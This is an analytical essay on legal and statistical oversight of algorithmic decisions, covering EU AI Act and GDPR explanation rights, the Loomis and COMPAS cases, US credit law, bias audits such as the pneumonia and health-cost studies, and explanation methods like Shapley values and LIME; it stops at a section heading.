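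Article 14 covers the people who oversee the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, it aims to minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination. Under the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, overseers must be able to properly understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, monitor it for anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, and interpret its output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system.

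Of the four conditions that Sterz and her colleagues set for effective oversight, Article 14 covers causal power and epistemic access well, partly addresses self-control through its clause on automation bias, and leaves out intentions. The article is weaker because every item it lists applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", and because the provider only has to make oversight possible. Whether anyone exercises that oversight depends on the deployer, which under Article 26 must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

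Article 86 gives a person affected by a decision the right to a clear and meaningful explanation if the deployer based the decision on the output of a stand-alone high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that this right, unlike the one in Article 22 of the GDPR, covers decisions in which a human took part. It does not apply to systems for critical infrastructure such as water and electricity. Under Recital 171, the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights.

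The explanation has to cover "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" and the main elements of the decision. A bank might write that its program gave the applicant a low score, mainly because of a career gap, and that an officer read the applicant's letter and confirmed the refusal. The bank could honestly write this whether the program was a points table or a neural network, as long as it could reliably find out that the career gap mattered.

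None of these provisions requires a model that is interpretable by design. The best argument that they do relies on Recital 72 and the claim that deployers cannot understand how a system works unless they can read it. But a recital cannot add a duty that the articles lack, and Article 14 mentions interpretation tools, which a directly readable model would hardly need. The Act lets providers choose between a simple model and a complex one with explanations attached. The Act may not even cover the simplest models, because its definition of an AI system covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs. If the lender's staff had drawn up their points table by hand, it would probably fall outside that definition, even though the line on career gaps would do the same harm.

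The Act also provides for outside overseers. Article 77, as set out in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, including equality bodies, obtain a system's documentation from the market surveillance authority when they need it for their work. They are entitled to it in accessible language. This provision links understanding to non-discrimination more directly than Article 14 does, because it makes the information available to people whose job is to look for discrimination.

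### When the AI Act's duties begin

Articles 13 and 14 do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for stand-alone high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days earlier and postponed them. They will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, which include those for employment and credit assessment (National Law Review, 2026), from 2 December 2027. They will apply to systems built into products from 2 August 2028.

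Article 86 has formally given people a right to an explanation since 2 August 2026, because the omnibus does not postpone the chapter that contains it. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the omnibus postpones the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Article 111(2) also exempts high-risk systems that were already on the market before the new dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Every system in use today was on the market before those dates, so it is hard to see who could rely on Article 86 at present.

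Under this exemption, a lender that installs a scoring program in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design may stay outside these rules for as long as it uses the program. But providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed significantly.

### What a refused applicant can find out

Europeans who want to know why an automated decision went against them depend mainly on the GDPR. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions of the kind that Article 22 covers. For years it was uncertain how much this required, until a case about a €10-a-month mobile phone contract clarified it. An Austrian operator refused the contract to a customer, called CK in the court papers, because CK had failed an automated credit check by the agency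 Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) remarks that the refusal was puzzling because CK's credit score was good.

An Austrian court held in a final decision that the agency had broken the GDPR by not giving CK meaningful information about the logic of the assessment, or at least adequate reasons for being unable to. According to the CJEU's press release, the court that had to enforce this decision did not know what to order and asked for guidance.

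On 27 February 2025, the CJEU ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22) that the agency must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach a result such as a credit profile. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and let people understand which of their data the system used and how. Neither the algorithm itself nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people could not follow them. The court suggests that telling people how far different data would have led to a different result might be enough.

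The lender with the points table could meet this standard in one sentence by telling the well-paid applicant with little debt that, without the career gap, the score would have been 80 instead of 40 and the lender would have approved the loan. A lender with a neural network could give the same kind of explanation after rerunning the application without the gap. The judgment thus requires an intelligible explanation but not an intelligible model. However, the explanation must cover what was "actually applied", and a company that cannot find out what its model did with someone's data cannot truthfully explain it. The judgment therefore gives companies some reason to avoid such models.

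Nine years after Goodman and Flaxman wrote about a "right to explanation", the court accepted that the GDPR contains one. The right still applies only to decisions covered by Article 22, but since the SCHUFA judgment these include credit scores that lenders rely on heavily.

Dun & Bradstreet also cited trade secrets as a reason to withhold information. The court ruled that a company claiming secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the applicant's and decides how much the applicant may see. Someone independent can therefore examine the information even if the applicant never does. National law may not generally exclude access where business secrets are at stake, and datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* explains that this made a provision of Austria's data protection act unlawful.

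### Secret scores in a Wisconsin court

The Wisconsin Supreme Court had dealt with a similar secret in 2016, in *State v. Loomis*. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to eluding a police officer and no contest to driving a car without its owner's consent, and received six years in prison. The sentencing court had seen a report that rated his risk of reoffending as high. The report came from COMPAS, a commercial program whose maker treated its method as a trade secret. The justices had to decide whether using such a score at sentencing violates due process, in part because defendants cannot challenge its validity.

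Loomis argued that no one can check a score's accuracy without knowing how the program produced it. The state replied that he had seen the scores and the itemised answers behind them, and could have corrected any mistakes (Midpage, *State v. Eric L. Loomis*). The court largely accepted the state's position. This access helps a defendant whose file lists someone else's arrest, but not one whose accurate answers are given too much weight. Discrimination is more likely to come from the weighting than from errors in the file.

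Loomis also objected that COMPAS took gender into account. Everyone in the case knew that the model treated men and women differently, but the court saw no need to correct this because using gender made the predictions more accurate.

Instead of requiring disclosure, the court restricted how judges may use the scores. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) reproduces the main limits. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and a judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report containing a score must carry written warnings about the score's limitations. One of these warnings, according to CloudNine, is that the company has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how the program weighs the factors. According to Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*,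 the court wrote that published analyses, including one by the news organisation ProPublica, "raise concerns" about how the risk factors correlate with race.

A Wisconsin judge therefore learns that the score may be unfair to minorities and that nobody in the courtroom can find out how, but it is not obvious what the judge should do with this information. Requiring independent reasons for the sentence does not help much. If those reasons are enough to support the sentence, the score either has no effect or has an effect that the reasons do not reveal. The CJEU's approach in the passenger case is more demanding, because the judges there, and normally the affected person, must be able to examine the program's criteria and how it works.

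### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American credit law has required explanations since the 1970s, long before lenders used machine learning. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give the applicant specific reasons or tell them that they can ask for the reasons. The duty applies whether a person or a program made the decision, so the lender cannot avoid it by adding a nominal reviewer. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, the lender must name the principal reasons and cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score.

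The reasons can be short, however. The official commentary on Regulation B advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and it does not require a lender to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Our lender could therefore write only "gap in employment". An applicant in Austria might also learn that the gap alone had changed the outcome.

For a few years, federal guidance based on this duty came close to requiring interpretable models. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) said that a lender may not use an algorithm for credit decisions if it is too complex for the lender to identify the reasons for a refusal. In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders may not pick reasons from the checklist on the bureau's sample form if those reasons do not accurately reflect why the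 model refused the application. For instance, if a lender cuts someone's credit limit because of where they shop, "purchasing history" is probably too vague a reason.

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the 2022 circular among the documents that the bureau withdrew on 12 May 2025. The duty to give specific reasons remains, because it comes from the statute and Regulation B, and neither contains an exception for complex models. A lender that cannot say why it refused someone still breaks the law. The withdrawal removed only the federal regulator's public statement that it reads the law this way.

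On 22 April 2026 the bureau published a rule removing the "effects test" from Regulation B and stating that ECOA does not recognise liability for disparate impact (indirect discrimination). The rule took effect on 21 July. The bureau had received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* (2026) reports that the test had been in the regulation since 1977 and that its removal follows a 2025 executive order against disparate-impact rules across the government. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) cautions that courts may not agree with the bureau's reading of the act. The rule does not change other statutes, such as the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme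 Court accepted disparate-impact claims in 2015.

If the lender with the points table refuses a woman because of a career gap, federal law still entitles her to learn that the gap was the reason. She may work out that the same line in the table excludes many other women. But on the bureau's reading, ECOA gives her no claim unless the lender meant to treat women worse, for example by using career gaps as a pretext. Without such intent, she can understand the decision and its effect on women but cannot use the act to correct it. Premise 5 therefore depends on the law as well as on people's willingness to act.

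### Colorado's change of approach

Colorado has moved in the same direction. From 30 June 2026, its AI Act of 2024, which is separate from the state's privacy law, would have required companies to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination by high-risk systems. A federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026), and the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) confirms that the 2024 act will therefore never take effect.

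Colorado's new law applies from 1 January 2027 to technology that "materially influences" important decisions about people, so it can still cover a company when a human makes the final decision. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) noted that a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI could delay that date. Companies must notify people before such a decision, explain an unfavourable outcome within 30 days, and provide for human review. According to Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout* (2026), each violation can cost up to $20,000.

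DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) points out that the state has dropped the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. That duty addressed discrimination directly, whereas the argument for interpretable models treats explanation and human review, which Colorado has kept, as means. Other laws against discrimination still apply to these companies. But the 2024 act would have required a company to look for a pattern such as the one in the points table before anyone complained. Under its replacement, the first person with a reason to look may be an applicant who has received a letter about a single refusal.

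## Whether oversight is possible without understanding the model

A woman with such a letter knows why the lender refused her, but not whether it refuses women more often than men. Someone has to look at many decisions to find that out. According to premise 3 of the argument for interpretable models, that person must also understand the model, because otherwise nobody can tell when its decisions are wrong.

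A common claim is that people cannot oversee a model without understanding it. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2024) reviews 175 articles, one of which calls understanding a system's logic "a precondition" for ensuring that it is fair. Deck and colleagues reply that anyone can check a model against the usual statistical standards of fairness by comparing its results across groups, without an explanation of how it works. The best evidence against this reply comes from a hospital study in which the results looked excellent.

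### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they scored 0.86, while logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted inputs, scored 0.77. The score is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, so guessing would score 0.5.

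*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the project rejected the networks anyway. Another method in the study produced readable rules, including one that gave patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalls that the doctors the team consulted considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia but thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that followed the rule and sent them home would have withheld the treatment that lowered their risk.

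Testing the models' accuracy could not expose this error. Researchers measure accuracy on patients whose records they kept out of the training data, but these patients had received the same care. Those with asthma survived more often in the test data too, so the rule improved a model's score. The test measured how well a model predicted deaths under existing treatment, whereas the hospitals needed to know who would die without it. More test patients of the same kind would not have helped, and sending asthma patients home to see what happened would have been unethical. The doctors recognised the problem because they knew something about intensive care that was not in the data.

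The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern, and they knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining the networks without asthma patients. They gave up on the networks because they could not tell what else needed correcting. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received unusually intensive treatment. They chose logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could fix this by changing one weight.

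Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a readable model on the records of 14,199 patients from the original study. Their model adds up a separate risk curve for each input, such as age or temperature, and for a few pairs of inputs. It scored 0.857, slightly better than the less readable methods they tried. The asthma pattern appeared again, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to protect patients, which nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause but say this needs further investigation.

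This is strong evidence that good test results are not enough, but weaker evidence that overseers must understand the model they oversee. In the 1990s, the team inferred what was wrong with the neural networks from a different model trained on the same data, without anyone reading the networks themselves. Even when overseers can read a model, they may not be able to tell why it contains a particular pattern. In the 2015 model, predicted risk jumps at about age 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, or that the jump may not be real. The first possibility would be evidence of age discrimination in hospitals, but the curve alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

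### Counting approvals

An auditor can calculate the lender's approval rates for women and men from a list of applicants' sexes and results, without seeing the points table, which deducts 40 points for a career gap of over a year. Suppose that 500 women and 500 men apply, and that 200 of the women and 50 of the men have such a gap. The lender refuses everyone with a gap and approves 80 percent of the remaining women and 80 percent of the remaining men. It therefore approves 0.8 × 300 = 240 women, or 48 percent, and 0.8 × 450 = 360 men, or 72 percent.

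The women's rate is 67 percent of the men's. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) describes the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's rule of thumb for hiring, that no group's acceptance rate should be below 80 percent of the highest group's. By that standard the table would need a closer look, although the rule applies to hiring rather than lending.

An auditor must also consider chance, since a small sample can produce a large difference by accident. The usual approach is to choose a sample large enough to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference (80% power), while accepting a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when there is none. If p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates and p̄ is their average, the number of decisions needed for each sex is approximately:

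n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5 percent risk and the 0.84 to the 80 percent chance. For rates of 48 and 72 percent, n is about 65, so a few days' applications might be enough. For 55 and 60 percent, n is about 1,530, so this lender would need to wait until about three times as many people had applied. The number is larger because the squared difference in the denominator is much smaller.

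Small groups are therefore hard to protect this way. If only 30 people from an ethnic minority apply each year, even a difference as large as 48 against 72 percent would take over two years to detect reliably. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) warns that comparing a ratio with a fixed threshold produces false alarms in small groups and misses real disparities in large ones. Ferrara recommends calculating the smallest difference detectable in a group of a given size. Outcome testing also requires data on each person's sex or ethnic origin, which an organisation may not have.

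A loan officer who reviews 240 files a day, half of them from women, sees enough decisions in one day to detect the lender's disparity. But the officer judges each file without tallying the results, and no single file looks unfair. The lender refuses a woman with a career gap, for example, but it would refuse a man with one too. An officer who sees only refusals is in a worse position. Women make up 65 percent of those refused (260 of 400), but this means little to someone who doesn't know how many women applied.

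The approval rates do not settle whether the lender is discriminating. The difference between the sexes disappears if the auditor separates applicants by career gap, because the lender approves 80 percent of both women and men without a gap, and nobody with one. The lender could cite these figures as proof that it treats men and women alike, and a critic could cite them to argue that the rule on career gaps causes the whole disparity. Both would be reading the figures correctly but would still disagree about whether the rule is justified.

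### Errors by race in Broward County

The best-known outcome test of a real model concerns COMPAS, the program whose secret score the Wisconsin court considered in *Loomis*. The news organisation ProPublica used a public records request to obtain the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and matched them with later criminal records. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) defines reoffending as an arrest for a new offence within two years, and higher risk as a score of 5 or more on COMPAS's scale of 1 to 10. The main figures cover 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants.

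| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Of those who did not reoffend, share rated higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Of those who reoffended, share rated low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Of those rated higher risk, share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

Black defendants who did not reoffend were thus nearly twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to have been rated higher risk. ProPublica found this without knowing the formula. However, it made a data error, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent, according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019). Correcting the error changes the rates in the first and last rows of the table but has little effect on those in the second and third, on which ProPublica's case mainly rests.

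Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, cited the last row to argue that the score was unbiased, since Black and white defendants rated higher-risk reoffended at roughly the same rate. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls this standard *predictive parity*. ProPublica's standard, *error rate balance*, requires the rates in the second and third rows to be equal across groups. COMPAS roughly meets predictive parity but fails error rate balance.

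Chouldechova proved that the two standards conflict whenever groups reoffend at different rates, unless predictions are perfect. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, PPV the share of higher-risk people who do, FNR the share of reoffenders rated low risk, and FPR the share of non-reoffenders rated higher risk. Then:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If PPV and FNR are the same for both groups but the reoffending rate, p, is different, FPR must also differ. Suppose that, for both Black and white defendants, 60 percent of those rated higher risk reoffend and the score misses 35 percent of reoffenders. If 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffend, the score would wrongly rate 45 percent of Black non-reoffenders as higher risk, compared with 28 percent of white ones. A score that met Northpointe's standard exactly could therefore produce most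 of the gap that ProPublica found.

Which standard matters more depends on how the score is used. Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, and that unequal error rates do harm when a high score brings a harsher penalty. Broward County used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's standard seems more relevant there, because it counts the people who might be jailed even though they didn't pose the predicted risk. Northpointe's standard is also reasonable for a judge who wants a score of 7 to mean the same for everyone. Neither standard accounts for the possibility that police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, which would distort every row of the table.

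Understanding the formula would not resolve this disagreement. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, found that a model using only a defendant's age was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's standard. Black defendants in the data tended to be younger, and younger people reoffend more often. Anyone can understand such a model, but people would still disagree about whether using it was fair.

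Because COMPAS was secret, however, no one could settle why its scores differed by race. ProPublica had also reported that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely than white defendants to get a higher score after allowing for prior crimes, later reoffending, age and sex. Rudin and colleagues object that this analysis got the role of age wrong. They estimated how COMPAS used age, subtracted that part from the score, and found that race then hardly helped predict the remainder. They concluded that the score probably depends only weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history. But they lacked many of the answers that go into the score, and they acknowledge that only the designers of COMPAS could check their reconstruction. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* likewise says that defendants and the public could not see what drove the disparity because the calculations were undisclosed.

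### Health costs and health needs

Researchers who studied a health-care algorithm had much better access. American health systems use commercial risk scores to choose patients for programmes that offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used score. The researchers had the scores, the data behind them and the later medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. A high score was an advantage, because the hospital automatically selected patients in the top 3 percent for its programme and asked doctors to consider others above the 55th percentile.

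At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

The researchers found this disparity in the outcomes only because they looked at health. The developer had trained the algorithm to predict how much a patient's care would cost, and it did this about equally well for both groups. At the median score, care for Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and care for white patients $4,995. An auditor who compared predicted with actual costs would have found almost nothing wrong.

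The explanation was that cost is a poor measure of need. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues discuss possible reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. Accurate cost predictions therefore underestimated how sick Black patients were, even though the algorithm did not use race as an input.

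Knowing the cause suggested a remedy, so Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way, each to predict a different outcome. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total costs, 21.0 percent when it predicted avoidable costs such as emergency visits, and 26.7 percent when it predicted active chronic conditions.

The most important fact about the algorithm was what it predicted, and a hospital could learn this from one line of documentation, however complex the model. Someone who read all the weights without questioning the choice to predict cost might have found them sensible, since sicker patients generally cost more. The pneumonia models had a similar flaw. They accurately predicted deaths under existing treatment, and this algorithm accurately predicted spending under existing access to care, but in both cases the hospital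 needed to know something else.

Reviewers can sometimes compare such targets without the original model, but someone must first suspect that the target is biased. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that identified the least biased of the three outcomes from the records of only 1,024 patients.

The hospital's doctors did little to correct the disparity. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who enrolled in the programme. If the hospital had enrolled patients at random among those with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3 percent, and the difference was not statistically significant in the article's test. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised it to 26.9 percent. The doctors had information from each patient's medical records and insurance claims, and many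 would have known the patient personally. It is unclear from these figures whether the doctors knew that the score predicted cost, so the figures cannot be used to estimate how much that knowledge would have helped.

### Medicine without mechanisms, and people without transparency

Some philosophers and legal scholars think the demand for understanding is misplaced. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, Alex John London (2019) points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and that how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Medicine has also adopted treatments based on plausible theories that later proved useless or harmful. London concludes that where causal knowledge is this incomplete, proven accuracy should count for more than an explanation, and that regulators should limit each system to tasks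 for which its accuracy and reliability have been tested.

The asthma rule is consistent with London's position, though it looks like a counterexample. Tests had shown that the neural networks could accurately predict deaths under existing treatment, not that they could choose which patients to send home. They would have failed a test of that second task, though no one could ethically run one. Researchers in a drug trial can assign patients at random and observe both groups. But a lender usually learns whether applicants repay only if it approves them, so it may never find out whether those with career gaps would have repaid. When the relevant test is impossible, inspecting the model may be the best check available.

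London's argument is also weaker when the concern is discrimination rather than medical error. A trial that shows a drug is safe and effective settles the main question about it. But a credit model can predict default accurately and still put women at an unjustified disadvantage, for instance if another model would predict just as well without using career gaps. Proven accuracy is part of the lender's defence, but an overseer must also examine the model's effects on each group and the alternative models.

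A different objection is that human decisions are often opaque too. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, review evidence for this and worry that critics hold machines to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reconstructs the reasoning in two steps: opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and if so, it is a mistake to be concerned that they should be more transparent.

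The objection is powerful against premise 3. A bank manager can supervise loan officers by asking for reasons, checking facts and comparing results, without knowing what happens in their brains. If that counts as oversight of people, it is hard to see why oversight of a model should require knowledge of its inner workings.

Hill rejects the argument, and one can do so while accepting the first of Hill's two steps, by rejecting the second. A prejudiced loan officer affects only the applicants assigned to that officer, and the bank can compare the officer's decisions with those of colleagues. If one model handles every application, the bank has no other decisions to compare, and the model repeats the same mistake each time. And if people's decisions are too opaque, we could demand more from people. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a stricter standard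 of transparency for algorithms, but only in certain kinds of situations.

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein, 2018) argues that discrimination can be easier to prove when an algorithm makes the decision than when a person does. Employers who discriminate may lie about their reasons or not know them, and nobody can rerun an interview with only the candidate's sex changed. With an algorithm, even one too complex to read, an investigator can examine the training data and the outcome its designers chose to predict, and can resubmit the same application with one detail changed each time.

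Testing a model without understanding it still requires access, so Kleinberg and colleagues want regulations that make organisations keep and disclose the necessary records. The two American cases support them. Obermeyer and colleagues knew the algorithm's target and inputs and could explain the disparity, whereas ProPublica and its critics had neither the COMPAS formula nor all of its inputs and still disagree about the cause. In the health-care case, a law requiring access to records for testing would have done more than one requiring simple models. It would have done less for the pneumonia patients, because no one knew which test to run until they had read a rule.

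### Exceptions, causes and disparities

The strength of premise 3 depends on what the overseer is trying to find out. It is most convincing when a reviewer must decide whether a case is an exception. For example, the well-paid engineer has a career gap because of parental leave but now has a secure job. An officer who knows only that a score of 40 means a one-in-eight risk of default cannot tell whether that figure already reflects her job security. Raising her score for it would count the same fact twice if the model had already used it, and ignoring it would be unfair to her if the model had not. The officer needs to know which facts the model used and, at least roughly, how much they mattered.

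The affected person can face the same problem. Rudin and colleagues describe Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner who was denied parole after someone entered incorrect information on his COMPAS form. He found the mistake but could not get the decision changed because he could not show that it had affected his score. Access to one's answers was the safeguard that largely satisfied the court in *Loomis*, but it did little to help Rodríguez because he did not know how the program used them.

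People can review some individual decisions without understanding the model. The Dutch benefits officials could clear a parent without knowing why the system had selected the application, because they were checking whether the facts on the form were true. When a system predicts that someone will default or reoffend, the reviewer has no such fact to check on the day of the decision.

Finding the cause of a disparity also takes some understanding, though often of the data or the target rather than the model's weights. The auditor in the lender example could trace the disparity to career gaps by comparing applicants with and without them, if the lender shared the inputs as well as the results. Such comparisons become much harder with hundreds of inputs that affect one another, and a readable model could then save much work.

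Premise 3 is false when the task is detecting a disparity between groups. ProPublica detected one even though the formula was secret, and the lender's auditor needs only two columns of data. An overseer with the power to suspend the system could act on those figures.

Equal approval rates are less conclusive than unequal ones. Ferrara points out that a model can favour a group on one input and penalise it on another, so the effects cancel out in the overall rates. If the lender also deducted points for something much more common among men, it might approve 45 percent of both sexes and still refuse every woman with a career gap. An auditor who compared only the overall rates would miss this. The points table would show both deductions, but the auditor would also need data on applicants to know whom they affected.

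## What an explanation can show about discrimination

Premise 4 of the argument for interpretable models is that someone who understands a model can recognise discrimination. An explanation may be wrong about the model, but suppose for now that the overseer has read an accurate one. A loan officer who knows exactly why the points table produced a refusal may still be unable to tell whether the refusal was discriminatory.

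### Seven claims about explanation and fairness

Researchers have been optimistic about premise 4. Deck and colleagues reviewed 175 articles, sorted their claims about explanation and fairness into seven types, and raised objections to all seven.

| Claim about explanations | Main caveat |
|---|---|
| They make models fairer | "Fair" has several conflicting meanings, and people can understand a model perfectly and still find it unfair |
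| They let people measure unfairness | A model that gives no weight to sex or race can still produce unequal results |
| They let people find the sources of unfairness | The answer depends on a definition of fairness and on assumptions about what causes what |
| They let people reduce unfairness | Making a model ignore sex or race can make it less accurate for women or minorities |
| They help people judge whether a model is fair | Organisations can choose explanations that hide problems, and even honest ones can mislead |
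| They make people feel more fairly treated | People may feel this way about an unfair model, and the feeling depends heavily on whether they got what they wanted |
| They let people apply their own ideas of fairness | Common explanations mostly show whether a model uses sex or race, which is a poor guide to whether its results are fair |

The claims about measuring unfairness, finding its sources and judging a model are versions of premise 4. The claims about reducing unfairness and applying one's own ideas of fairness are closer to premise 5, that people will correct the discrimination they recognise. The claim about feelings has little to do with either premise, since making an applicant feel better about a discriminatory loan refusal does not change the refusal.

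Deck and colleagues complain that many of these articles are vague. They want anyone who makes such a claim to specify the kind of explanation, the kind of fairness, how one leads to the other and who benefits. Their caveats show that each claim can fail, but they don't establish how often this happens.

### Three forms of explanation

A woman with a high income, low debt and a career gap of over a year would score 60 + 20 − 40 = 40 points on the points table. The lender would refuse her because she needs 50. There are three common ways to explain a result like this.

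One is to divide the score into *feature contributions*, which are amounts that each input added or subtracted. A popular method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. If a model has M inputs, the contribution of input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here S is a set of inputs that does not include i, and the sum covers every such set. The term v(S) is the average score when the inputs in S have this applicant's values and the others vary as they do among applicants generally. The second bracket is the change in that average when i joins the set. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. Jain, Reddy and Ghosh (2020) point out in *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations* that the contributions and the average score add up to the applicant's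 own score.

Suppose half of the lender's applicants have high incomes, 30 percent have high debt and 25 percent have a career gap. The average score is then 60 + 10 − 9 − 10 = 51. The lines of the table do not affect one another, so each contribution is the applicant's points on that line minus the average points on it. The woman's contributions are 20 − 10 = 10 for her income, 0 + 9 = 9 for her low debt and −40 + 10 = −30 for her career gap. Adding these to the average gives her score, 51 + 10 + 9 − 30 = 40.

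Another way to calculate contributions is *local linear approximation*, as in the widely used tool LIME. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's file, runs them through the model and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. It chooses the weights w that minimise:

Σ π(z) [f(z) − (w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w_M z_M)]²

In this formula, z is an altered copy, f(z) is the model's score for it, and π(z) is larger for copies that resemble the original file. In *Can Explainable AI Explain Unfairness?* (2021), Alikhademi, Richardson and colleagues trained a neural network on the COMPAS data and used LIME to explain why it rated one defendant high risk. The main reasons were more than four earlier offences, the length of a stay in jail, and being 45 or younger.

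The points table is a weighted sum, so LIME should give the career gap a weight of −40, compared with a Shapley value of −30. Both figures are correct. The weight is the effect of having a gap instead of not having one, while the Shapley value compares this woman with an average applicant, whose score is already somewhat lower because some applicants have gaps. A reviewer who doesn't know which method produced the figure could easily misread it.

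A *counterfactual* explanation tells applicants what would have changed the result. A program looks for the file x′ that is closest to the applicant's file x, by some measure of distance d, and that the model would approve:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≥ 50

For the woman, the answer is a file without the career gap, which would score 80. Other applicants may have several answers. For example, someone with a low income, high debt and no career gap scores 30, but could reach 50 with a higher income or 60 with less debt. Whoever designs the explanation decides which of these answers the applicant gets.

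*Global summaries* describe the whole model instead of one decision. The points table is its own global summary. For a more complex model, developers may average the size of each input's contributions across all applicants. In this example, the averages are 15 points for career gaps, 12.6 for debt and 10 for income, so career gaps matter most. Some summaries leave out the direction of the effect. Alikhademi and colleagues note that the importance scores of a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, rank the inputs without showing whether each one raises or lowers someone's risk.

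A man with the same file gets the same score, contributions and counterfactual as the woman. Sex does not appear in any of these explanations because it is not an input.

An overseer might look for the use of a protected characteristic, the use of a proxy for one, or an unjustified disadvantage. Explanations are more useful for finding some of these than others.

### Protected characteristics among the inputs

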